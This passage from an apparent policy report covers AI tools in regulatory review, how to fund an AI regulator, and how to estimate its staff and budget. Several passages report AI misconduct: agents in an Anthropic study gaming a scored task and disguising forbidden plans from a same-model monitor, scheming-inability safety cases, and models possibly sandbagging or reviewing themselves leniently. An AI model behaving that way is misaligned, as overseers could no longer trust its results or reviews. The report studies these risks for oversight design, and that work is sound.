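The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, launched a language-model assistant called Elsa on 2 June 2025. The agency uses it to speed up scientific reviews, including reviews of clinical trial plans, according to *FDA launches agency-wide AI tool 'Elsa' ahead of schedule* (2025) from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

The claimed time savings are large but poorly documented. When the tool launched, the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, cited one scientific reviewer's experience. The law firm Fox Rothschild has since repeated a claim that the tool can review a submission in six minutes. A proper measurement would include the time staff spend checking the output and compare the errors in reviews done with and without the tool.

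*FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that some staff found Elsa accurate and helpful while others reported wrong answers. In July, Pharmaceutical Executive (2025) relayed a CNN report in which six unnamed current and former officials described the tool's faults, including citations of studies that don't exist. One said that "anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable". If that is right, Elsa saves the least time on the most important work, because staff have to check its output.

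In June, a month before that report, FDA officials claimed that Elsa cannot hallucinate (invent facts) when staff use it on a document library, according to RAPS's *FDA: If used for document libraries, Elsa cannot hallucinate*. Restricting a model to real documents should reduce invented citations, but the model can still misread a real study. The FDA has since connected Elsa to HALO, its consolidated data platform, so reviewers no longer have to bring data to the tool, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The 2025 complaints may therefore be out of date, but no independent measurement of the newer version's accuracy appears to be public.

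### Nuclear licensing and automated testing

The NRC has been more cautious. In January 2026 it was using two AI tools: SimplifAI, which finds and drafts text for licensing and oversight work, and Microsoft's Copilot, for office tasks. It was still preparing or testing others, including products from OpenAI and Google. The NRC's *How We Are Using AI* states that these tools do not replace professional judgement and gives no measured savings. ACRS slides list further plans for 2026, including trials of AI agents and a tool for acceptance reviews, in which the NRC decides whether an application is complete enough to examine.

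The most precise figures come from outside the NRC. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) claims that a proposed process would cut the time for a nuclear review by 65% and the labour by up to 77%. The NRC has not adopted this process, so the figures are not evidence of savings there.

AI tools may help applicants sooner than they help the regulator. In a US Energy Department demonstration, a tool made by the company Everstar produced a 208-page chapter of a licence application in about a day, which normally takes a team four to six weeks. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that an expert judged the result about as good as a first draft. If AI developers can produce safety cases as quickly, regulators will receive longer files and more frequent revisions, which could use up any time their own tools save.

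UK AISI has automated much of its testing. Its Inspect software, which it released publicly in 2024, gives a model a set of exercises, records what it does and scores the results, sometimes with a second model as the grader. The institute doesn't appear to have published how much staff time this saves. It has traced some low scores to refusals and faulty tools, so people still need to check automated results.

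### Experiments with safety arguments

Researchers have tested language models on assurance cases, which include safety cases and similar arguments about security and reliability. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to find defeaters, or reasons to doubt a claim, in cases about the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider and a drone's battery. Of the 123 defeaters experts had already listed, the model fully matched more than half, partly matched more than a third, and missed 17, or about 14%. It also suggested five useful new ones, such as birds attacking the drone.

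GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, so its error rate is mainly of historical interest, but the kind of defeater it missed is still worth testing for. For example, one claim concerned how the collider's protection system would respond to the loss of a particular radio-frequency signal. An expert had asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, but the model accepted that it was.

Whether a frontier safety case holds can depend on unstated assumptions. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind assumed that a model would need the stealth of a top human to cause such harm. The reviewers pointed to two incidents that required no stealth: a faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed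 8.5 million computers in 2024, and bad trading code that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012.

That review took six people about four person-months. No one appears to have published an experiment checking whether a current model would find the same fault in the same safety case. This would be a good test, provided the model had not already read the human review.

Later experiments with defeaters had fairly good results. In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025), a model generated 171 defeaters. About 52% stated specifically what was wrong, where and why, and only about 5% were beyond repair. Eight practitioners who tried the method added about 32% of the suggestions to their own cases. The practitioners and the model each found some defeaters that the other had missed.

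These error rates depend heavily on who does the marking. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) compared two experts' ratings. When the experts rated how well each defeater about a car's cruise control explained its reasoning, they agreed on 42 of 75 (56%), while chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement. An automated classifier predicted expert ratings well, but it was trained on defeaters on which the experts agreed, so it may be less reliable on disputed ones.

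*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested fuller reviews by having four models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek write 960 reviews of assurance cases. The models consistently found at least half of the duplicate labels accidentally left in some of the cases, but not all of them, even though this is a clerical check. Gemini 2.0 Flash also wrote that two goals with the same label lacked evidence, when one of them had it. A human assessor found most of the reviews reasonably useful when the models had detailed instructions, but the study had no expert answer key from which to calculate an overall error rate.

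In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA's Graydon and Lehman (2025) surveyed 14 earlier works and concluded that none had shown such uses to be effective. Many of the test cases were small academic examples that the models might have seen in training. Graydon and Lehman also questioned the usual comparison with unaided experts. If a model mostly repeats common kinds of defeater, a printed checklist might help people as much. A regulator should test that cheap alternative before buying an AI tool.

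### Anthropic's automated researchers

The best recent evidence for automation comes from a narrower task. In the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner built agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and told them to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as deception and giving in to jailbreaks. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw the score and tried again.

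The agents succeeded on all ten behaviours, and their best methods also worked on a test they had never seen. The study compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who covered seven of the behaviours and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

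The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because they could learn from each result while the researchers could not revise their ideas. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck raised it somewhat. Chen and colleagues caution that the results may not extend to open-ended research whose quality is hard to check.

The study suggests that a regulator's agents could do well at tests with a clear score, such as searching for fine-tuning that restores a hidden ability. It provides little evidence that they can judge a safety argument, which has no such score. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) found that even on data analysis, human experts did better on average than a frontier model and varied less. A regulator should therefore run an automated analysis several times and look at the worst result as well as the average.

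Some agents in Anthropic's study also cheated. The monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance. Others copied the format of the test or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. The true rate could be higher, because the monitor and the agents were both Claude Opus 4.8, so the monitor might have missed tricks that the model does not classify as cheating.

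### When the developer under review supplies the tool

The NRC can use OpenAI's and Google's models without a conflict of interest because neither company designs the reactors the NRC reviews. But for an AI regulator, the best reviewing tool may come from the company whose safety case is under review. If the tool runs on that company's servers, the company might be able to see which passages worry the reviewers, or change the model during the review. Contracts and secure hosting can reduce these risks.

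Shared blind spots are harder to deal with. If a model learned in training to treat a behaviour as harmless, a copy of that model may overlook the behaviour in a transcript. A model that hides its abilities during tests might also review itself leniently, although there is no public evidence that this has happened in a regulator's review.

Using tools from several suppliers helps only if the tools make different mistakes. If two tools each miss 20% of serious errors and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 4%. But if both miss the same 15% of errors and their other mistakes are independent, together they miss about 15.3%, so the second tool adds little. Yu and colleagues found that models from different suppliers barely agreed in their ratings yet had much the same weaknesses, including invented facts and missed gaps. Disagreement between tools is therefore poor evidence that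 one will catch what the other misses.

Running an open-weight model on its own machines would let the regulator keep its questions private. The model might be a few months behind the best closed models, but that hardly matters for checking citations.

### Measuring a tool with planted errors

A regulator can measure how many errors an AI tool finds by planting some in old safety cases. In a hypothetical example, staff add 50 faults, of which 30 are clerical, such as wrong citations and contradictory figures, and 20 are unsound assumptions. They run the tool on these files and then on a new safety case, where it raises 40 objections. Staff confirm 13 of them as genuine.

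| Kind of error | Planted | Found | Detection rate | Confirmed in the new case | Estimated total | Probably still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical | 30 | 27 | 90% | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Unsound assumption | 20 | 8 | 40% | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| All | 50 | 35 | 70% | 13 | 20 | 7 |

The estimated total is the number of confirmed errors divided by the detection rate, so four confirmed unsound assumptions at a rate of 40% imply ten in total. Although the overall detection rate is 70%, six of the seven errors that probably remain are unsound assumptions, which could overturn the whole argument. The regulator should therefore have its experts focus on the assumptions and leave most of the citation checks to the tool. Checking the 40 objections would take 20 hours at half an hour each.

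Twenty planted assumptions are too few for a precise estimate. With eight found, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 22% to 61%, which would leave about 3 to 14 unsound assumptions hidden. The method also assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. That is doubtful, because staff can plant only the kinds of error they can think of.

Real mistakes would make a better test. METR found several in its reviews of Anthropic's reports, including a badly designed staff survey. A regulator could give a tool the original report and see whether it finds the same mistakes, as long as the tool's training data did not include METR's review. The regulator would regularly need new cases, and would have to keep them from the tool's supplier.

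### Human sign-off

Requiring an official to sign each review makes someone responsible for it, but does not ensure that anyone checks the work. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that people overseeing AI tend to trust its output too readily, tire of alerts and run short of time. Graydon and Lehman add that supervising a model is a different task from doing the analysis, and that nobody knows how well people do it. Sign-off has also failed without AI, as when QinetiQ endorsed the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports.

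*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) argues that agencies must design their procedures so that staff actually check a model's output. One way is to have reviewers write down the weakest points of a safety case before they see the tool's list. This takes longer, but it keeps the tool's list from determining where they look and gives the regulator an independent list to compare with the tool's.

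The regulator can also test the reviewers who sign off on the AI tool's reports. A manager could occasionally insert a false finding into a report, or remove a genuine one, and correct the report before anyone acts on it. If reviewers approve 12 of 20 altered reports without noticing the error, their approval provides little protection, and the regulator should give them fewer reports or more time.

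## Paying for the regulator: public budgets, user fees and levies

A regulator has to pay its reviewers, even if AI tools let a small team review more safety cases. The money can come from taxpayers, from a fee for each review, or from a levy on the whole industry. CAISSI and UK AISI both run mainly on taxpayers' money, and UK AISI gets far more of it.

### What the two institutes receive

CAISI received $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop. Transformer puts the centre's funding at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. The loan covers only two years, so it is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff.

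H.R. 9363, a bill to write the centre into law, would authorise $20 million a year. The House Science Committee approved it on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. FedScoop reports that he offered an amendment for that amount and withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. Transformer reports instead that a House rule capped the bill at $20 million and stopped larger amendments before anyone formally introduced them. The Great American AI Act, a broader draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million, but they had not introduced it by July.

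Authorising money only permits Congress to spend it, so the centre also needs an appropriation to provide the money. The 2027 fiscal year began on 1 October, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* (2026) was still a draft on 12 November. The draft would give $414.2 million to the bureau that runs export controls, according to the committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. That is about 41 times CAISSI's 2026 appropriation. H.R. 9363 does not appear to have become law, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the newly elected members take their seats in January.

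UK AISI has about £66 million (roughly $89 million) a year. Mint also mentions that the government gave it £240 million in 2025. This is probably a total for several years rather than extra money, since it equals a little over three and a half years of funding at £66 million a year.

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It is unclear how many years the money covers. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes some other spending in the package as "per year", but news reports give the £120 million as a single sum. Spread over three years, it would raise the institute's annual budget by about 61%, to £106 million. Over five years, it would raise it by 36%, to £90 million.

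Britain's technology trade body, techUK, had asked for the increase, according to its *Budget Bytes* (2026). But some of the new money may make it harder for UK AISI to recruit. The same Budget provides £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The unit will probably want to hire many of the same people.

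### How the funding models compare

Funding a regulator from the public budget keeps it independent of the companies it reviews but makes it depend on politicians. A government that cares about AI safety can increase an institute's funding in one budget, as Britain did, but one that doesn't can hold it at $10 million for three years.

Income from per-review fees rises and falls with the workload. At the NRC's hourly rate of $337, the 48,000 hours of reviewing in the earlier 20-model example would bring in $16.2 million a year. If developers released only 12 models the next year, income would fall to $9.7 million, though the regulator would still need a biologist and a security specialist. Developers could also reduce their fees by calling a new model an update.

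| | Appropriation | Fee per review | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Depends on each budget | Falls when developers submit fewer models | Steady unless a large payer leaves |
| Independence from developers | Strong | Weaker if companies bargain over the service they get | Weaker if one company pays a large share |
| Independence from politicians | Weak | Partial | Partial, because lawmakers can still cap spending |
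| Speed of growth | Fast if politicians want it | Follows the workload, often after the work has arrived | Fast if the regulator can recover its full costs |

A levy is better for funding permanent staff, as the NRC's annual fees show. Congress still decides how much the NRC can spend, so a levy does not remove political control. US agencies must by default hand the fees they collect to the Treasury, so CAISSI would need Congress's permission to keep any.

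### What medicine companies pay for

The FDA is the best-known example of a regulator that charges for reviews. In the early 1990s companies often waited more than two years for a decision on a new drug, partly because the agency had too few reviewers. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies and hire more staff. In return, it agreed to meet deadlines. Congress has to renew the arrangement every five years, and the current version expires in September 2027.

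In the 2026 fiscal year, a drug application to the FDA cost about $4.7 million if it included clinical data and half that if it didn't. The company owes the fee when it applies, and the FDA doesn't refund the money if it rejects the drug. Companies also pay about $440,000 a year for each approved drug. Although this system is the standard example of a user fee, it is mostly a levy, because the FDA sets its rates so that annual charges bring in 80% of the revenue and application fees 20%.

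User fees of all kinds paid for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human medicines in the early 2020s. For drugs with a new active ingredient, the agency does a 60-day initial check, then aims to complete 90% of standard reviews within 10 months and 90% of priority reviews within 6 months. If the agency misses a deadline, the company still can't sell the drug, whereas OpenAI's proposal would let a developer release its model after a missed deadline.

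The fees sped up reviews. GAO reported in *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002) that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

GAO's figures provide little support for critics' argument that the FDA became too lenient once company fees paid for its reviewers. Companies later withdrew, for safety reasons, 3.10% of the new drugs approved in the eight years up to 1992 and 3.47% of those approved in the next eight years. But withdrawals are rare, and these rates don't count drugs that stayed on sale with a serious new warning.

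The evidence against deadlines is somewhat stronger. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data and the analysis. The researchers corrected their data but stood by the main finding. If they are right, hurried reviewers approved some drugs they would otherwise have questioned for longer.

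Companies also influenced how the FDA used the money. The agency negotiates its goals with the industry before each renewal of the fee program, and for the first ten years the law did not let it spend the fees on monitoring drugs after approval. An AI regulator with the same restriction could use fees to review a model before release but not to investigate what the model did afterwards. The law should therefore let the regulator spend fees on both, and Congress should set any deadlines without negotiating them with developers.

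### New York's levy on AI developers

New York will make large frontier developers pay for the office that oversees them. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the Department of Financial Services to charge these developers "in pro rata shares" for all direct and indirect costs of administering the law. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share. If it does not pay on time, the office can hold a hearing and then impose a penalty equal to the amount owed.

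The levy in New York's RAISE Act appears to be the first specifically on frontier AI developers. Neither California's law nor earlier versions of New York's bill had one, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). On 27 March 2026, the governor signed the amendment that added the levy (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has no annual levy on model providers to fund the AI Office.

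The office, called DIGIT, is still very small. On 21 September the governor announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). More staff were due to join in the following weeks and months, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The Ukrainian news site Finance.ua reports in *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ* that the state budget includes $10.4 million for computer systems and a team to implement the law, but this figure needs confirmation from a state document.

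By 30 November, developers could register through an online portal. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reminds them to plan for the levy but gives no amounts. The law does not specify how to calculate each developer's share, and the method matters a great deal to smaller developers. If five companies split $10.4 million equally, each would pay $2.08 million, which is 0.35% of annual revenue for a company with $600 million and 0.003% for one with $70 billion.

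New York's Department of Financial Services already funds its supervision of insurers by charging them in proportion to the premiums they collect in the state, so an insurer that collects 3% of the premiums pays roughly 3% of the cost. In 2023 the department adopted a similar system for cryptocurrency companies, which it bills during the year on estimated costs and again once it knows the actual costs. The cryptocurrency system is a useful precedent for AI because it also involved a new industry with few licensed companies.

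Revenue would be a better basis than profit for an AI levy. The EU caps its supervisory fee for large online platforms at 0.05% of their worldwide net income, so a platform that makes a loss can pay nothing while its profitable rivals cover the cost. A frontier developer could likewise avoid a profit-based levy by spending all its revenue on computing power.

Donations will pay for some of the reviewing in New York. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes a new centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital, more than five times the budget reported for implementing the law. The state should publish the donors' names and any stakes they hold in AI developers, because a gift can create the same conflict of interest as a fee but isn't subject to the rules that govern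 fees.

### What $100 million would cost the developers

OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion in late September 2026, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) put Anthropic's revenue run rate above $65 billion at the end of July. Neither figure is audited. A run rate projects recent sales over a whole year, so it can be well above a company's actual revenue.

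If the two companies shared a $100 million levy in proportion to these figures:

- Combined revenue: $70 billion + $65 billion = $135 billion
- Levy as a share of revenue: $100 million ÷ $135 billion = 0.074%
- OpenAI's bill: about $52 million
- Anthropic's bill: about $48 million

A levy that funded a regulator at ten times CAISI's appropriation would take about six and a half hours of the leading developers' combined revenue. Even if both run rates were twice the true figure, the levy would be only 0.15% of annual revenue. The developers can afford that, so objections to a levy have to be about fairness, independence or the regulator's powers.

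### When one of five payers leaves

A levy on a few companies is less stable than the insurers' levy. Suppose a regulator needs $100 million a year and charges five developers according to revenue. Developer A then closes its frontier business. The table shows what happens if the regulator can still recover its full costs, and what happens if the law caps the increase in each bill at 10%.

| Developer | Original bill | Full cost recovery after A leaves | Increase limited to 10% |
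|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 million | $0 | $0 |
| B | $35 million | $58.3 million | $38.5 million |
| C | $12 million | $20 million | $13.2 million |
| D | $8 million | $13.3 million | $8.8 million |
| E | $5 million | $8.3 million | $5.5 million |
| Total | $100 million | $100 million | $66 million |

Under full cost recovery, the other four companies' bills rise by 67% through no fault of their own. Under the limit, the regulator loses $34 million, enough to pay for 68 people at the NRC's full cost of about $500,000 each. The regulator would have less to review without A, but it would still need specialists in every field. A long court case over A's bill could have a similar effect while A withheld the money.

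A large payer can also affect a regulator without leaving. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a former US bank regulator, relied on charges to the banks it supervised, and Washington Mutual supplied 12% to 15% of its revenue. A Senate investigation in 2011 found that the regulator had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank from 2004 to 2008 but had not forced it to fix them. Washington Mutual failed in September 2008, and Congress later abolished the regulator. Money was probably not the only reason for the regulator's leniency. If five AI developers paid equal shares of a regulator's income, each would supply 20%, more than Washington Mutual did.

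Banks could also change regulators by changing their type of licence, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007 when it moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision. An AI developer would find it harder to escape New York's levy, because the law covers any frontier model that operates in the state, wherever the company is headquartered. A national levy on every large developer selling in the country would be harder still to avoid.

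The regulator could protect itself with a reserve equal to its largest payer's annual bill. In the example, adding $10 million a year to the levy would build a $40 million reserve in four years. This would give the regulator about a year to adjust after A left, and lawmakers could promise to cover any remaining shortfall. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic paid all of the extra $10 million, it would cost them about 0.007% of their combined reported revenue.

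## Estimating the staff and budget of a frontier AI licensing regulator

The size of a levy depends on how many people the regulator employs. No country yet licenses frontier models, so any estimate is for a hypothetical regulator, one that every large developer must satisfy before releasing a model and that has its own reviewers, inspectors and testers. Published methods give staff estimates from about 100 to nearly 4,000 people. A calculation based on the work the regulator would do gives about 250 people and $138 million a year.

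### The nine-industry study

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) examined auditing in nine industries, including aircraft, medical devices and company accounts, to learn when governments do it themselves and when they leave it to private auditors. Public bodies did more of the auditing where accidents could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the evidence was sensitive, claims were costly to check and a few firms dominated the market. Frontier AI may have all of these features. They concluded that if it does, a public body in the US or EU could need hundreds of auditing staff.

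Their main estimate took three steps:

1. Count the government staff who audit each industry. Where budget documents did not separate auditing from other work, the researchers usually split the staff equally among the listed tasks.
2. Divide by the industry's revenue.
3. Multiply by $25 billion, the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024.

| Industry | Auditing staff | Staff per $1 billion of revenue | Scaled to a $25 billion AI industry |
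|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 36 | 66.7 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | 28.9 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | 11 | 13.6 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 6.5 | 100–200 |
| Securities ratings | 30 | 0.2 | Under 30 |

The nuclear figure is the least reliable. It divides the number of staff by the size of the market for cybersecurity at nuclear plants, which the study puts at $0.36 billion, rather than by what the plants earn. The division also looks wrong, since 36 people divided by $0.36 billion is 100 people per billion dollars.

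The aviation figure depends heavily on the equal split. About 1,370 of the 1,822 people come from the FAA's Flight Standards service, which assumes that a third of its staff do certification, inspection and enforcement, and that four-fifths of that third do auditing. The other 452 or so come from aircraft certification, the work closest to reviewing a new model. Counting only those 452 cuts the AI estimate from about 720 people to about 180, which is close to the figure for medical devices.

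Stein and colleagues called their numbers "initial, rough approximations" and warned that an industry's size need not match its demand for audits. Revenue growth since 2024 has proved the warning right. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue run rate, about $135 billion in the summer and autumn of 2026, is more than five times the study's figure for the whole American industry. At that revenue, the medical-device ratio gives a staff of about 880 and the full aviation ratio about 3,900. Some of the revenue comes from outside the US, so these results are too high even on the study's own terms. The larger problem is that a developer can sell five times as much of the same model without creating any more material to review.

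The method also leaves out the people who develop audits. This matters more in AI than in aviation, because AI reviewers need new exercises every year, while most aviation tests already exist. The study assumed that finished models would be audited before deployment, but several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened while developers were still testing.

The same study contains a second estimate that does not use revenue. Eleven people from AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits estimated how many staff it would take to audit one model if the risks proved serious. They estimated that four of the tasks would each need 10 to 100 people for a month: attacking the model with expert help, drawing out its hidden abilities, studying how people use it, and assessing its effects on society. Together, all the model-testing tasks would take 47 to 429 person-months, so a regulator that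 audited 12 models a year would need 47 to 429 people for this work. The true range is probably narrower, because all the low guesses, or all the high ones, are unlikely to be right at once.

### Estimates from think tanks and budget offices

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2026 that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all the tasks the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave it, or $26 million a year for a minimal version. The larger sum includes $24.6 million to develop tests and standards and $13.7 million to run tests and monitor the field.

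IFP's cost assumptions imply a headcount for each budget. IFP allows $350,000 per person, adds 10% for other overheads, and then adds 10% for contracts and 8% for computing. On that basis, $84 million pays for about 185 people and $26 million for about 57. The president's 2027 budget request of $27 million would pay for the minimal version.

IFP may have underestimated the cost of testing. It assumes that tests can run for many years before they need major updates, so the engineers who build them can soon move to other work. Hacking exercises have not gone that long without major updates. IFP's estimate was also for an evaluation institute, which, unlike a licensing regulator, needs no inspectors and doesn't have to defend license refusals in court.

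Official budget scores are of little use in estimating the staff and budget of a frontier AI licensing regulator, because they cover narrow bills. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2024) expected a bill on voluntary AI guidelines to require one NIST employee, at an average cost of $270,000 in 2025. CBO estimated that H.R. 9720 would cost $3 million over five years, enough for about two employees (*H.R. 9720, AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, 2024). When another bill proposed a $10 million AI centre at NIST, CBO did not estimate how or when the centre would spend the money (*H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*, 2024).

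The closest official estimate is for a proposed California ballot initiative that would create a seven-member commission to certify frontier AI companies every year, review planned capability increases and, in limited circumstances, delay them. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) expected the initiative to cost "tens of millions of dollars annually", including some work for the courts and the state's Department of Justice. Its letter gives no headcount. The commission would also certify independent evaluators, so it might not need a large testing team of its own.

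### A calculation from the work

The number of reviewers a regulator needs is the total hours of review work in a year divided by the hours each reviewer can spend on it. The number of other staff depends on how many developers the regulator inspects and how much testing it does itself. The table gives one plausible set of inputs.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 6 | The number of firms that Stein and colleagues assumed |
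| Full reviews | 12 a year | Two new models per developer |
| Reviews of updates | 24 a year | Four per developer |
| Hours per full review | 4,000 | Assumption, explained below |
| Hours per update | 800 | One-fifth of a full review |
| Productive hours per person | 1,500 a year | The NRC's average is 1,481 |
| Inspectors | 28 | Three resident at each developer, plus ten at headquarters |
| Testers | 120 | UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff |
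| Managers, lawyers and support staff | 30% on top | Assumption |
| Cost per person | $350,000 a year | IFP |
| Computing | $50 million a year | Assumption |

The 4,000-hour figure is based on the earlier estimate of 600 hours for METR's shorter review of Anthropic. Reviewing four kinds of risk at 600 hours each would take 2,400 hours. The remaining 1,600 hours are for questioning the developer, combining the specialists' findings and writing a decision that could survive an appeal.

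The sum is:

- Full reviews: 12 × 4,000 = 48,000 hours
- Updates: 24 × 800 = 19,200 hours
- Reviewers: 67,200 ÷ 1,500 = 45 people
- Reviewers, inspectors and testers: 45 + 28 + 120 = 193 people
- With 30% for other staff: about 250 people
- Cost: 250 × $350,000 + $50 million = about $138 million a year

Some of these inputs could easily be too low. At the NRC's ratio of resident inspectors to other oversight staff, the regulator would need 54 inspectors instead of 28. The NRC's managers and support staff add about 61% to the rest of its reactor workforce, about twice the 30% assumed here. But IFP found that UK AISI and METR have only one support person for every six to ten technical staff. A licensing body's ratio of support staff would probably fall between the two, since it needs lawyers and a formal record of each decision but has no reactors or regional offices.

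The computing budget is probably too high. Applying IFP's 8% to this regulator's staff costs would give only $7 million. The larger budget leaves room for long agent tests, which could cost up to $19 million a year for cyber risks alone, and for the regulator's own machines.

The calculation also assumes that work arrives evenly through the year, which it won't. In an average month, 45 reviewers have about 5,600 hours between them. Two full reviews and two updates in the same month would need 9,600 hours, or 77 reviewers. Hiring the extra 32, with their support staff, would add about $15 million a year. The extra staff would have idle time in quiet months, but without them, two developers could cause a backlog by launching close together.

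### Which inputs change the result most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Staff | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 250 | $138 million |
| 12 developers instead of 6 | 332 | $166 million |
| The same developers release twice as often | 309 | $158 million |
| Testing team doubles to 240 | 407 | $192 million |
| AI tools save 30% of reviewing and testing hours | 186 | $115 million |
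| Technical staff earn salaries of $500,000 | 250 | $197 million |
| Technical staff earn $2 million, to match the developers' largest offers | 250 | $486 million |
| Computing costs 8% of staff costs | 250 | $95 million |
| A full review takes as long as an average NRC design certification | 2,075 | $776 million |

Hours per review have by far the largest effect on the estimate because their plausible range is so wide. The NRC's design certifications averaged about 179,000 hours, 45 times the figure assumed here. An AI regulator would be unlikely to need that long, since it would not have to check a power station's pipes and valves. It also could not spend that many hours, because finishing such a review in a month would require more than 1,400 people working on a single model.

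Doubling the time for every review and update would add only $20 million to the budget, because reviewers make up less than a quarter of the technical staff. Reviewers would outnumber the 120 testers only if a full review took more than about 13,400 hours.

Among the more ordinary changes, raising pay would increase the budget most. Doubling the cost of each employee would add $88 million, while doubling the testing team would add $55 million. Few governments would pay every technical employee $2 million, and they would not need to, because such offers are rare. Paying 20 specialists $500,000 salaries would add only about $6 million.

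The 30% saving from AI tools is a guess, since no regulator has published a reliable measurement.

### Comparison with other regulators

| Method | Staff |
|---|---|
| Medical-device ratio, $25 billion of revenue | 100–200 |
| Medical-device ratio, $135 billion of revenue | About 880 |
| Full aviation ratio, $135 billion of revenue | About 3,900 |
| Expert estimates for 12 model audits | 47–429, without inspectors or support staff |
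| IFP's fully funded CAISSI | About 185 |
| NRC staff per reactor, applied to six developers | About 110 |
| FAA's Boeing office, applied to six developers | About 280 |
| Calculation from the work | About 250 |

The expert estimates are the most useful check on the calculation because they cover the same tasks as one part of it, which has 32 people reviewing new models and 120 testing them. That total of 152 is well inside the experts' range, but the range is too wide to rule out much.

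Staff per licensee is a poor basis for an estimate because it depends too much on what counts as a licensee. A reactor is a single machine that changes slowly, while an AI developer may have several models on sale and others in training, so the NRC's 18 people per reactor would probably be too few per AI developer. Boeing is closer to an AI developer in size and complexity. But the 47 people in the FAA's Boeing office mostly oversaw Boeing's own engineers, and the 737 MAX crashes are a reason to treat that number as a minimum.

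Revenue is a good guide to what the industry can pay. The $138 million would be about 0.1% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined run rates. California's proposed commission could charge companies up to 0.5% of the revenue they earn in the state, so $27.6 billion of sales there could raise $138 million.

The California estimate, in the tens of millions of dollars, is compatible with the $138 million estimate. Without the testers and the computing budget, the regulator would need about 95 people and cost $33 million a year. Most of the difference in cost therefore comes from whether the regulator runs its own tests. California could move that cost to independent evaluators, but its commission would then need enough technical staff to check their work.

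For the EU, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites a proposal for 100 full-time staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 to implement the whole AI Act. The unit does not license models, so 100 is compatible with an estimate of 250 for a body that does. Both figures are far above the 35 to 40 people the unit had in mid-2026.

### How long it would take to hire them

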